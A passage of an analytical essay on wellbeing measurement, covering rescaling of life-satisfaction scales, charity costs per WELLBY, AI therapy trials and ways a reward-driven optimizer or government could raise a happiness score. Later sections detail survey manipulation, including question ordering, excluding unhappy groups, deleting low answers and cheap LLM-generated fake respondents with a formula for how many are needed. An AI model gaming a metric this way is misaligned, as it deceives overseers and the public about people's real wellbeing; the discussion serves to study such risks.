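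Founders Pledge tested this view in the same way as it had tested growth, replacing GDP with measures of health, pollution and safety nets. Improvements in health were either much more weakly associated with happiness than growth was, or negatively associated with it. Less pollution and better safety nets were associated with falling happiness. O'Connor replied that the safety-net figures appeared to measure spending, which rises automatically when people lose their jobs or grow old, whereas his European study measured how generous the policies were.

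His reply is reasonable about safety nets, but it would be odd if better health did nothing for people's lives. More likely, comparing noisy trends across a limited number of countries misses many real improvements. If so, the weak result for growth is also less informative than it looks.

### When the scale moves

All of these tests rely on a 7 meaning the same thing from one decade to the next. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) examine what happens if there is rescaling, a change in what each number stands for. If people can imagine a much better life than their grandparents could, the top of the Cantril ladder now stands for a better life, and so does a 7.

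Prati and Senik write the difference between rescaling and the hedonic treadmill as two formulas. Let *c* be a person's circumstances and *a* her aspirations. The function *h* gives her actual satisfaction, and *f* turns that satisfaction into a number on the survey:

Treadmill: rating = f(h(c, a))

Rescaling: rating = f(h(c), a)

On the treadmill, higher aspirations make a person less satisfied. With rescaling, her satisfaction still reflects her circumstances, but she rates her life by a stricter standard. Either can keep ratings flat, so we cannot tell from current ratings alone which is happening.

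Some surveys also ask people to rate their lives as they were five years earlier. Respondents give both answers in the same interview, presumably on the same scale. Prati and Senik compare the remembered rating with the one that people gave at the time, and treat most of the difference as rescaling. With the American figures, the first step works like this:

1. In 1959–63, Americans rated their lives at 6.59 on average. Prati and Senik use the scale of that time as their fixed yardstick.
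2. In 1964–68, Americans rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92.
3. People tend to remember their past ratings as slightly too low. Prati and Senik estimate this error at 0.12 points and add it back, which gives 6.04.
4. The same period now has two ratings, 6.59 at the time and 6.04 in memory. The difference of 0.55 is the rescaling.
5. If the whole scale has shifted upwards, they add 0.55 to the current rating and get 7.36. If the bottom has stayed in place and the scale has stretched, they multiply by 6.59/6.04 and get 7.43.

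They repeat the calculation for each five-year period and link the results. In the version with a shifting scale, the corrected rating is:

current rating + sum of (rating at the time − remembered rating − 0.12)

The American data run from Cantril's interviews in 1959 to Gallup's surveys in 2008. The corrected figures in the table use the 1959–63 scale.

| Period | Real GDP per head | Reported rating | Corrected, scale shifts | Corrected, scale stretches |
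|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | $18,562 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1979–83 | $29,939 | 6.57 | 9.63 | 10.75 |
| 2004–08 | $50,770 | 7.11 | 12.68 | 17.21 |

Reported ratings rose by about half a point in 45 years, and part of that rise may come from changes in the surveys. Corrected ratings roughly doubled if the scale shifted and rose even more if it stretched. Taken literally, the corrected ratings imply that the average American in 2004–08 had a better life than the best one people could imagine in 1959. This is hard to believe, and Prati and Senik advise against concluding that American happiness more than doubled.

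### Can people remember how satisfied they were?

The correction requires the average error in people's memories of their past satisfaction to stay the same however far back they look. Prati and Senik estimated this error by asking 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate how their lives had been at the time of the first survey. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points too low on average. They also asked 557 people in Britain to recall their past income, which doesn't depend on how anyone uses a happiness scale. The average error was about the same after two years as after one.

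Neither test covers the five-year gap in the American data, and small errors accumulate because the method links ten periods. In the published averages, people remembered their earlier lives as 0.74 points worse than they had rated them at the time. If the true memory error were also 0.74, about six times the two-week estimate, there would be no rescaling to correct for. Prati and Senik still found an increase with errors of up to 0.6, but at 0.6 the shifting-scale version would reach only about 8.4 in 2004–08 instead of 12.7.

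Easterlin instead thought that people remember the past as worse because they recall their old circumstances and judge them by their present aspirations. A man who lived happily in a small flat in 1990 might now think he was miserable there, because he would hate to go back. The two-week test can't detect this mistake because few people's circumstances change much in that time, and the income test can't because remembering a salary doesn't require judging how good it was.

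Evidence from crises shows that people don't always remember the past as worse. Ukrainians rated their lives at 4.66 on average in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, during the Russian invasion. But when asked in 2023 about their lives five years earlier, they gave an average rating of 6.56. With the correction, average satisfaction falls by between 1.4 and 2 points instead of staying flat. The war seems very likely to have made Ukrainians less satisfied, so the corrected figures are more believable here. Still, people who compared their old circumstances with the war would also have given the past a high rating, even if they didn't remember how they had felt.

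Prati and Senik also checked whether their index follows events in people's lives. In a British panel, events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained about 3% of the changes in ordinary ratings and 10% or 11% of the changes in corrected ones. The index also agreed better than ordinary ratings with people's own judgement of whether they were more satisfied than a year before. That agreement is partly a result of the method, because the corrected change is calculated from current and remembered ratings that people gave in the same interview.

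These results make some rescaling likely, but they don't show how much occurred. Prati and Senik think both processes probably occurred, so that actual satisfaction rose more than the reported ratings but less than the corrected ones.

### Gains that earn no reward

Suppose that American life satisfaction really rose by two points on the 1959 scale. The reported average rose by only half a point, so an optimizer responsible for the whole improvement would have been credited with a quarter of it. Growth would then be a reasonable way to produce WELLBYs but a poor way to produce reported point-years. The optimizer need not know whether people rescaled their reports, which would mean real progress, or adapted, which would mean none, because its score is the same in both cases.

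Rewarding the corrected index would give the optimizer more credit for real gains, but also a reason to persuade people that their past was worse than it was. Rescaling can hide harm as well as improvements. If Ukraine's reported average was the same during the invasion as five years before, an optimizer rewarded for that average would have received no less reward for letting the war happen. It might even learn to keep the score up by lowering people's standards.

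An optimizer that cares only about the next few years still has a good reason to look after the economy, because ratings fall sharply in recessions. O'Connor cites evidence that happiness responds more strongly to economic losses than to gains. A minister with four years in office could therefore do more for average ratings by preventing a recession than by raising long-run growth.

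## What a real gain in life satisfaction costs

Economic growth raises life satisfaction across a whole population, but only very slightly for each person. Therapy can give a depressed woman in Uganda a much larger gain, and a charity can pay for it without waiting for the economy to change. Evaluators have estimated the cost per WELLBY of about two dozen such programmes, and it ranges from about the price of lunch to more than the price of a new car.

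### How evaluators work out the price

To price a WELLBY, evaluators need to know how much a programme raises people's life satisfaction, how long the gain lasts, how much the rest of the household benefits, and what the programme spends per person. They then divide:

cost per WELLBY = cost per person treated ÷ (recipient's WELLBYs + household's WELLBYs)

Plant and colleagues did this for StrongMinds, a charity that offers six sessions of talking therapy to people with depression or anxiety in Uganda and Zambia. Trained volunteers lead the sessions because both countries have too few professionals. The calculation goes roughly like this:

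1. They collected 84 randomised trials of psychotherapy in low- and middle-income countries. They combined these with a trial connected to StrongMinds' own programme and with the charity's before-and-after records, giving more weight to the evidence they judged better.
2. They reduced the estimate to allow for weaknesses in the evidence. For example, they multiplied it by 0.69 because journals tend to publish successful trials, and by 0.90 because volunteers may be slightly less effective than professionals. Those two discounts alone remove 38%.
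3. They estimated that every other member of the household gets 16% of the recipient's benefit. Households in these countries have three or four other members, so this adds about half as much again.
4. The total came to 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated.
5. Treatment costs $45 per person, and $45 divided by 1.80 is $25 per WELLBY.

If there are 3.5 other people in the household, the recipient's own share is about 1.15 WELLBYs. Plant and colleagues estimate that the effect lasts four years. A gain that shrinks steadily to zero over that time would have to start at about 0.6 points to total 1.15 WELLBYs. If the gain disappeared within one year instead, the price would be about $100. If it lasted four years but we ignored the rest of the household, the price would be about $39. The household estimate calls for some caution because it comes from six studies, none of which followed the families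 of the charity's own clients.

Friendship Bench, a similar charity in Zimbabwe, produces less than half as much benefit per person (0.80 WELLBYs). But it spends only $17 per person, so each WELLBY costs slightly less, at $21.

### From $9 to $8,691

Plant and colleagues' comparison for the World Happiness Report 2025 includes 19 estimates for previously evaluated charities that readers can fund. These estimates range from $9 to $8,691 per WELLBY, a 942-fold difference, with a median of $70. The March 2026 edition of the Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* updates the comparison. Its 24 estimates range from $9.49 to $8,691, a 916-fold difference.

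The table shows some of the 2025 figures. The last two rows are rougher calculations, which Plant and colleagues left out of their range.

| Programme | What people receive | Where | Cost per WELLBY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Earth | Less exposure to lead | Ghana | $9 |
| Taimaka | Treatment for acute malnutrition | Poorer countries | $15 |
| Friendship Bench | Talking therapy | Zimbabwe | $21 |
| TECHO | A small emergency house | Poorer countries | $70 |
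| Royal Voluntary Service | Volunteering during the pandemic | UK | $82 |
| GiveDirectly | $1,000 in cash | Poorer countries | $132 |
| Football Beyond Borders | Sport, tutoring and counselling | UK | $8,691 |
| Cash for homeless people | 7,500 Canadian dollars | Canada | $19,994 |
| Guide Dogs | A guide dog | UK | $40,767 |

Most of the difference seems to come from where people live and how badly off they are. Producing a WELLBY with cash costs about 150 times as much among homeless Canadians as among GiveDirectly's recipients. Part of that gap may come from the estimates, since Plant and colleagues assumed the benefit lasted two years in Canada and eight years for GiveDirectly, and the Canadian trial had only 115 participants. Among the Swedish lottery winners, each WELLBY cost even more, about $65,000 if their gain of 0.07 points per $100,000 lasted for 22 years.

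But some gains are cheap in rich countries too. Volunteering with the Royal Voluntary Service cost less per WELLBY than cash transfers in poor countries, and a randomised trial with about 4,000 participants supports that estimate.

The cost per WELLBY varies even more among government policies than among charities. Plant and colleagues cite an estimate that publicly funded therapy in the UK has a negative cost per WELLBY, because it saves the government more than it costs. Extending an allowance for older people's heating bills in Britain would cost about $100,000 per WELLBY. If the estimate for therapy is right, an optimizer that has to balance a public budget should fund therapy even if it could alter reports for nothing.

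The cost of a gain in life satisfaction depends largely on whose costs we count. Therapy from Walking with the Wounded, a British charity for former soldiers, costs $1,675 per WELLBY, although it may save the government money. The charity pays for the sessions but doesn't receive the extra taxes when a client goes back to work.

### What a WELLBY is worth

The British Treasury judges a WELLBY to be worth £15,920, but producing one may cost more or less than that. Officials can use the figure to decide whether a programme is worth its cost.

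Plant and colleagues used an older Treasury value of £13,000 per WELLBY. Football Beyond Borders has the highest cost per WELLBY in their main comparison, but at £6,953 it is still below that value. Guide Dogs, which is outside the main comparison, is above it at about £32,600.

Treating the Treasury's value as a production cost would greatly exaggerate how hard it is to improve lives. At the exchange rate that Plant and colleagues used, £15,920 is about $19,900, or roughly 280 times the $70 that the middle charity needs. If the Treasury paid a contractor £15,920 for each reported point-year, a contractor who could produce real ones for £80 would honestly earn a profit of £15,840 on each. The payment would also give a dishonest contractor a strong reason to fake them. The Treasury's value therefore affects how much an optimizer is willing to spend on either method, but it doesn't determine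 which method is cheaper.

### How reliable are the prices?

The most uncertain part of these estimates is how long gains last. Action for Happiness, a British charity, runs a six-week course that raised life satisfaction by about one point in a randomised trial. The researchers measured this gain two months later, and the evaluators assumed that it stayed constant for a year and then vanished. The course costs £80 per person, so they estimated a cost of £80 ($100) per WELLBY. If the gain had vanished right after the survey, the cost would have been £480 per WELLBY. If it had faded with a half-life of two years, each participant would have gained about 2.9 WELLBYs, at about £28 per WELLBY.

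The three charities with the lowest cost per WELLBY in the 2025 comparison also have the longest assumed effects. Plant and colleagues assume that the benefits of Pure Earth and Taimaka last a lifetime, and that those of icddr,b, which offers educational play to young children, last 32 years. These gains may be real, but a minister who faces an election in four years would get little credit for them, partly because surveys of adults don't measure small children's life satisfaction. For such an optimizer, therapy for adults may be a better choice than reducing lead exposure, even though it costs more per WELLBY.

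Many trials don't measure life satisfaction, so evaluators have to convert their results from other scales. In the Football Beyond Borders evaluation, for example, students at risk gained 2.4 points on a mental wellbeing questionnaire, which the evaluators multiplied by 0.24 to get 0.576 points of life satisfaction. They assumed that only the 26% of students who were at risk had benefited, so the average gain across all 2,401 students was 0.15 points. A different conversion rate would change the price per point in proportion, and a small benefit to the other 74% would also change it.

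The quality of the evidence also varies widely. The $9 estimate for Pure Earth relies on two correlational studies with 947 participants in total, and Plant and colleagues rate the relevance of this evidence as low. Friendship Bench costs more than twice as much per WELLBY, but a cautious donor could reasonably prefer it because its estimate uses 95 studies with more than 35,000 participants.

The evaluators may be biased. Plant and his co-authors work at the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities to donors, and its cost estimates tend to be lower than those of the three other evaluators. The institute says this is because its researchers look for the most cost-effective charities in poor countries, while the others mostly evaluate British charities that asked for an evaluation or were convenient to study.

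This explanation is plausible. Another evaluator, State of Life, put the price at $39 per WELLBY for Tearfund, a religious charity that works in poorer countries, which is close to the Institute's figures. However, no charity in the 2025 comparison has estimates from two evaluators, so we can't check directly whether the Institute is more generous. The middle price also depends on which charities are included. Adding more British charities would raise it, even if no programme had become more expensive.

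A thousandfold range could remain even after many errors of this kind. To eliminate it, evaluators would have to be far too optimistic about nearly all the cheap programmes and far too pessimistic about nearly all the expensive ones. The individual prices are therefore much less certain than the conclusion that prices differ enormously.

### AI advice and AI therapy

Conversations with an AI system cost very little, so they would be a cheap way to raise life satisfaction if they had lasting benefits. So far, randomised trials support this only for people in distress.

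The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested personal advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers assigned 2,302 people to talk with the model for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later, and 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the model's advice.

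Following the advice brought them no extra benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on an index that combined ten wellbeing questionnaires. At the follow-up, they scored only 0.02 lower (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Giving the model personal information about the user helped slightly but didn't lift the advice group above the hobby group. The trial had no group that talked to nobody, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. But average wellbeing was roughly back to its starting level by the follow-up, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely.

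A single conversation may be too short to raise life satisfaction, but a French experiment tested regular ones. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Their life satisfaction fell compared with a control group that carried on as usual, and they felt lonelier and ate more dinners alone.

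*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that people in the AI group of the 12,365-person experiment enjoyed the conversations. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which leaves people less inclined to go out or call a friend. Ratings of the conversations would therefore have been a poor guide to their effect on people's lives. A company that rewarded its chatbot for pleasant conversations could have lowered its users' life satisfaction without noticing.

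Human company seems to help more with loneliness than a chatbot does. In a two-week student trial that PsyPost describes, students who exchanged daily messages with a randomly chosen peer became less lonely, while those who wrote to a supportive chatbot did not. Pairing students also costs little, so an AI system might do more good by introducing people to each other than by keeping them company.

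The most encouraging result comes from a study in Mexico, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress and gave half of them an app called Mindsurf, while the other half waited six months for it. The app's AI agent uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood.

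Over those six months, the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. In the control group, 62% of the women had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of those with the app. The gain lasted even though the share of women using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 10% by week 26. Women with six months of access did no better than those with three. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned useful habits early on, such as better sleep routines, and kept them up without the app.

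Six months of access costs about $6 per user at scale. The researchers didn't express the benefit in WELLBYs, but a rough conversion is possible. If life satisfaction improved by the same 0.29 standard deviations and answers were spread as widely as in the Swedish survey, the gain was about 0.56 points. Over half a year that is 0.28 WELLBYs, at about $21 each, almost the same price as therapy from Friendship Bench. Mental health and life satisfaction don't always improve together, so the true price could be several times higher. It could also be lower, because this calculation leaves out any benefits after six months and any benefits to the women's families.

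Other therapy chatbots have a more mixed record. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.40 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten trials tested chatbots that used prewritten replies instead of generating new ones, so the result is weak evidence about current AI systems. Only four of the trials followed people after treatment ended, for three months at most.

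The trials with clear benefits gave a structured programme to people with symptoms, whereas the British and French trials tested more open-ended conversations among ordinary adults. Distressed people may have more to gain, or structured therapy may work better than open-ended conversation. Nobody can separate these explanations yet, because the trials also differed in length, country and technology.

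### Do the cheap gains run out?

Some real gains are cheap, which weakens the premise that improving lives takes a lot of resources. An indifferent optimizer might well start with therapy, malnutrition treatment or a mental health app. Most of the cheap gains are among people who are very poor or ill.

An optimizer can use cheap programmes in poorer countries only if the people there count towards its score. A British minister whose reward depends on British life satisfaction gains nothing from therapy in Zimbabwe. Among the British charities in the 2025 comparison, the cheapest WELLBY costs $82, about nine times as much as in Ghana.

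It is harder to say how many WELLBYs an optimizer could buy at these prices, because none of the evaluators tried to model how costs change as a programme grows. Plant and colleagues explain that this is difficult, and that charities rarely receive sudden offers of far more money than they can spend. Ranking the charities from cheapest to most expensive doesn't show how many people each programme could help before its own price went up.

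The cost per person may fall at first as more people use an AI therapy app, because most of the expense goes into building and running the platform. But finding suitable users takes effort. In the Mexican trial, 825,727 people saw the advertisements and 1,964 took part, or about one in 420. The women who responded were interested in digital support, and there might be fewer like them among the next million viewers.

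The number of people who need help also limits how far treatment can raise average life satisfaction. If 5% of adults in a rich country were depressed and a programme restored the 1.3 points that depression takes from each of them, the national average would rise by only 0.065 points, apart from any benefit to their families. Even a perfect, very cheap treatment would not raise the average by a tenth of a point. The optimizer would have to find the rest of that gain among people who are not depressed, and some of the British programmes in the comparison already cost thousands of dollars per WELLBY.

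## Changing the question, the sample or the records

In early 2009, Americans rated their lives about 0.6 points lower when an interviewer had just asked them about politics. In the example above, curing every depressed adult would raise the national average by only 0.065 points. Moving a few questions to another part of the questionnaire costs almost nothing and can change the average about nine times as much.

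Someone who does this on purpose to raise the score is corrupting the instrument. Gallup did it by accident and lowered the score, then ran an experiment that measured the effect unusually well.

### A few questions about politics

In January 2008, Gallup began interviewing about 1,000 Americans a day about their wellbeing. It was an election year, so Gallup put its political questions first, immediately before the Cantril ladder. Deaton (2012) used these interviews to study the recession in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* and found that the life ratings made little sense. They seemed to have fully recovered by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. The largest change in three years came on 6 April 2009, when ratings jumped by more than a doubling of GDP per head would predict, although nothing in that day's news could explain the jump.

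The explanation was a series of changes to the questionnaire:

1. Until early January 2009, interviewers asked everyone about politics first.
2. From 6 January, they asked only a randomly chosen half. The other half started with the ladder and rated their lives about 0.6 points higher.
3. On 6 April, Gallup added a question after the political ones, about whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap between the halves fell to less than 0.1 points.
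4. In August, Gallup cut the political questions from two to one, and the gap disappeared.

People were randomly chosen to hear the political questions, so differences between the two groups cannot explain the gap. Deaton's explanation is that Americans disliked politics so much that thinking about it made them view their own lives less favorably. Only 25% of Americans approved of Congress at the time.

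In the same surveys, unemployed people rated their lives about 0.8 points lower than people with full-time jobs. The political questions therefore lowered the average as much as if three-quarters of the population had lost their jobs. Deaton also estimated how ratings vary with income:

difference in rating = 0.412 × ln(ratio of incomes)

By this formula, incomes would have to more than quadruple to offset a drop of 0.6 points. The recession itself should have had a much smaller effect. Deaton calculated that a 5% fall in income and a five-percentage-point rise in unemployment would lower the average rating by only 0.06 points, because most people keep their jobs even in a severe recession.

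About 16 questions later, people who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. They also reported slightly more stress, but no less happiness or enjoyment.

Gallup later revised its published figures for 2008 by estimating how people would have rated their lives without the political questions. This raised the average rating from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans who were "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%. Gallup announced the revision and explained its method, so this was an honest correction. But any such correction requires assumptions, as Deaton points out. A government could choose assumptions that make past wellbeing look better or worse.

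The experiment is weaker evidence of how far an optimizer could push a score up, because Gallup gained its 0.6 points by undoing a mistake. A survey that already asks about life satisfaction early, as the OECD recommends, has no such mistake to undo. Its designers would need an opening question that makes people feel better about their lives, and Gallup didn't test any. However, a new government could ask about politics first in its first year and drop those questions before the next election. The score would then rise by several tenths of a point during its term.

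Choosing a good day for the interviews would help an optimizer less. Deaton found that Americans reported more happiness and less stress at weekends, but their ladder ratings hardly varied over the week. An optimizer could therefore gain by interviewing people on Sundays if it were rewarded for yesterday's mood, but not if it were rewarded for life satisfaction.

### Phone calls, web forms and missing people

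People also give different answers depending on how they are surveyed. In a large British survey from 2011 and 2012, people consistently reported higher wellbeing by phone than face to face (Dolan and Kavetsos, *Happy talk*, 2016). In Luxembourg, people who filled in a web form were more likely to report low wellbeing than people who answered by phone (*Comparability of web and telephone survey modes*, 2017).

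Politeness fits the results from Luxembourg, since people may not want to tell a stranger that they are miserable. It doesn't fit the British results, because people should be at least as polite to an interviewer in their living room as to one on the phone. The people who answer in each way may also differ. The Luxembourg researchers tried to account for this by comparing web and phone respondents with similar characteristics, but such matching cannot remove differences that a survey doesn't record.

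Changing the survey method is an attractive form of corruption because it can have an honest purpose. A statistical office that replaces home visits with phone calls saves on travel and may also raise the score, so the extra points would cost an optimizer less than nothing. Switching to web forms may lower the score, so an optimizer would have a reason to resist it even if it saved money.

Statistical offices do make such changes. Statistics Flanders measured wellbeing in face-to-face interviews from 2008 to 2018 and later moved to online and paper questionnaires. Verlet and Callens (2025) compare the two kinds of survey in *Modes and Measurement of Subjective Well-Being in Flanders* to see how the switch affected the results. Without such a comparison, nobody could tell whether a change in the score after the switch reflected a change in people's lives. In 2025, the OECD reported that much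 of the newer evidence, including work on question placement and survey methods, supported its existing guidance. A government that follows the guidance every year has fewer opportunities to change the score by changing the survey.

It can also change who answers. The effect of leaving a group out is easy to calculate:

rise in average = share of people left out × gap between their average and everyone else's

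An optimizer rewarded for raising average reported wellbeing could leave the 5% of adults who are depressed out of the survey. This would raise the average about as much as curing them, and it would cost far less.

But by the same formula, leaving people out often raises a score only slightly. If 10% of adults were unemployed and were 0.8 points less satisfied than the rest, leaving them all out would add only 0.08 points. To gain 0.2 points, the optimizer would have to leave out one person in 15, who were about three points less satisfied than everybody else, and few groups are both that large and that unhappy.

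Even honestly run surveys leave some people out. According to *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, the Gallup World Poll covers civilians aged 15 or older who do not live in institutions. Prisoners and long-term psychiatric patients therefore don't count towards their country's average. If 1% of adults lived in institutions and were three points less satisfied than the rest, leaving them out would raise the average by 0.03 points. This matters little for comparisons over time as long as the share stays the same, but a government could raise its score by moving more unhappy people into institutions.

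Leaving people out is harder to notice when an office does it by making less effort to reach them. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, suggest that a government could send reminders to non-respondents who are probably content, but not to those in areas with high unemployment. This need not break any rule, and the office spends less on reminders. The office could then remove the lowest answers as "outliers", on the grounds that those respondents can't have been serious.

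### Why a target invites distortion

Bruno Frey has made the general case against happiness targets, first with Stutzer and then more strongly with Jana Gallus. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that once a happiness index is a policy goal, "it can no longer be trusted" to reflect how happy people are, even if it was perfectly accurate before.

If voters judge a government by a single number, a government that fears losing an election has a strong reason to raise it. It can do so honestly, for example by reducing unemployment. Frey and Gallus also describe "dubious" methods, such as asking questions in a favourable order, and "illegitimate" ones, such as deleting the answers of dissatisfied people and inventing satisfied ones. A government can also announce that a different index is better. Wellbeing has many measures, including life satisfaction, daily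 mood and the share of time spent feeling bad, and some of them will usually have risen.

They give two reasons to expect more manipulation of a happiness index than of economic statistics. One is that a single index attracts all the attention, whereas a government that wants to look good on unemployment, inflation and debt has to falsify several figures at once. The other is that nobody can check a person's answer against an observable fact, so if a statistician changes a 4 to an 8, there is no receipt or bank statement that would expose the change.

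Citizens have reasons to distort the index too. Under a right-wing government, a left-wing voter may understate her satisfaction to make the government look bad, and a right-wing voter may overstate his. Lying has no downside for them except perhaps a bad conscience, and Frey and Gallus doubt that many people would be troubled by it.

These distortions partly cancel out. If 45% of respondents supported the government and added a point to their true answer, while 40% opposed it and took a point away, the average would rise by only 0.05. Frey and Gallus accept that nobody can predict the direction of the net distortion. In a sample of 1,000, a single voter who says 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.007 points. She may do it anyway to express her anger, just as people vote in elections that one vote almost never decides. An optimizer can't easily rely on such answers to raise its score,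 because a government unpopular enough to need the help would probably have more opponents than supporters.

Frey and his co-authors therefore recommend that governments not maximize a happiness index. Frey and Stutzer object that maximizing one would reduce citizens to "metric stations", which supply readings while somebody else decides how to use them. They argue that people value having a say as well as getting good results, so governing by survey could make people less happy even if the survey were accurate. An accurate survey would also leave open whether happiness should be the goal. A single mother, for example, may care more about being responsible for her children than about how satisfied she is.

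Frey and Gallus would rather have governments create the conditions in which people can pursue happiness in their own way, with free media, competing parties and local decision-making. Happiness research would inform the political debate without settling it. They also recommend publishing many indicators, because it is hard to manipulate all of them consistently. They want happiness measured by a body as independent as the central banks of Germany and Switzerland.

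Their own safeguards weaken their claim that a happiness index becomes untrustworthy as soon as it is a goal. If an independent office can limit manipulation, the index might remain informative. Their argument is most convincing for a government that controls the survey and needs a good result to stay in power.

### Other official figures under pressure

No government has yet made a happiness index the only measure of its success, so the best evidence comes from economic statistics that matter politically. Frey and Gallus cite a 2012 report in The Economist that inflation in Argentina was close to 24%, when the official rate was 9.7%. They also cite the European Commission, which in 2010 identified several instances of "deliberate misreporting of figures" in Greece's deficit and debt statistics.

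Other governments stayed within the law. To join the euro, countries had to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP and their public debt below 60%. Frey and Stutzer write that many used accounting tricks to do so. Some governments also stopped counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, which lowered the unemployment rate without giving anyone a job. Leaving unhappy people out of a wellbeing survey could raise the average score in the same way.

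Even an international organisation that is independent of any one government can have reasons to please it. In 2021, the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by how easy it is to run a company, after an outside law firm reported that senior Bank officials had pressed staff to improve China's position.

These cases support the claim that officials will alter important figures even when they risk exposure, but they don't show how often this happens. Frey and Gallus call the manipulation of economic statistics the rule rather than the exception, but admit there is little research on its extent. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude falsifications that were never discovered.

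Frey and Gallus's examples are all economic statistics, and they name no happiness index that a government has falsified. Gallup revised its 2008 figures, but it disclosed the revision, so this doesn't count as falsification. The lack of an example is only slightly reassuring, because few politicians have had much to gain from a better happiness score.

A false happiness index may also be easier to expose than Frey and Gallus suggest. Nobody can verify one person's answer of 8, but another pollster can survey a new sample of the same population and compare the averages. If each survey has 1,000 respondents and answers are spread as widely as in the Swedish lottery study, chance alone will rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.17 points. A government that added half a point would therefore have to explain the discrepancy, but one that added a tenth of a point would probably go undetected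 in any single year.

### Invented respondents

A government that controls the data can type in false answers. An outsider, such as a company or a foreign state, has to get them into the survey. That used to require people willing to fill in questionnaires, but AI systems can now do it much more cheaply.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers online surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and political affiliation. It ran mainly on OpenAI's o4-mini. Researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch bots and careless people. The program made ten errors in 6,000 trials of these checks. Each completed survey cost about five cents.

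Westwood also calculated how many invented respondents it would take to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 invented respondents would have been enough to change the leader, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

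These numbers are small partly because the polls were close. If two candidates are almost level, a few answers decide who leads. Average life satisfaction has no such threshold unless somebody creates one, for example by paying a bonus when it reaches 7.5. Without one, each false answer raises the average only a little, so the optimizer needs more of them to produce a noticeable rise.

Westwood did not insert false answers into any of these polls, and he says the danger has limits. Anyone inserting false answers would need accounts with the companies that run online panels, and the companies would have to select those accounts for the survey. Surveys that anyone can join are the most exposed. A survey based on a random sample of home addresses or phone numbers is probably immune, because an invented person has neither.

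Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying in a panel. They distinguish between people who use AI to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey after somebody gives them the link, and programs that stay in a panel for months without human help. Westwood tested a program of the second kind. Panel companies such as Prolific track each account's behaviour and devices over time and look for groups of accounts that act alike. Nobody in this dispute has shown that a large number of AI respondents could avoid those checks for long.

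This is a strong objection to the claim that online surveys in general are in danger. It also fits Westwood's method, because he produced most of his data without entering the answers into a survey website. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is less fair. According to his paper, he published the code behind his analyses and withheld only the scripts that submit answers, to prevent misuse.

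Both sides of the dispute have something at stake. The reply has five authors, one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, and the company's business depends on researchers trusting online respondents. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply, but this is weak evidence of who is right, since journals reject letters for many reasons.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, paid for by Prolific, of how common AI respondents already are. Researchers collected about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of them as probably not human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

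Even the flagged responses may not have come from modern AI systems. They were inconsistent and showed poor understanding, whereas the chatbots the researchers tested on the same survey did better than humans on almost every measure. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author, therefore suspects that the flagged responses came from older, simpler bots.

In a separate test, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. The test was small enough that a tool that missed one AI respondent in 50 would still have about an 8% chance of catching all 125. It also covered only five AI systems, and a program built to avoid detection might get past the tool. Westwood, who declined to work on the study, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify its claims because Prolific has not released the tool.

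The low numbers are still useful evidence about surveys today, since most online surveys pay respondents and so already attract fraud. They are weaker evidence about a survey whose result is worth much more money. A typical survey in Westwood's example pays $1.50, while a government or company might gain millions from a better wellbeing score.

### Seventy-two answers for $3.60

Suppose that 1,000 people have an average life satisfaction of 7, and an optimizer wants to raise it to 7.2 by adding invented people who all answer 10. If *N* is the number of real answers, *m* their average and *d* the rise it wants, the number of false answers is:

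n = N × d ÷ (10 − m − d)

Here that is 1,000 × 0.2 ÷ 2.8, or 71.4, so the optimizer needs 72 false answers. The total rises from 7,000 points to 7,720, and the average across 1,072 responses is just over 7.2. At five cents each, the false answers cost $3.60.

Other changes to the data require similar numbers.

| Way to raise the average from 7 to 7.2 | Answers affected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Add invented answers of 10 | 72 |
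| Change answers of 7 to 10 | 67 |
| Delete answers of 3 | 48 |

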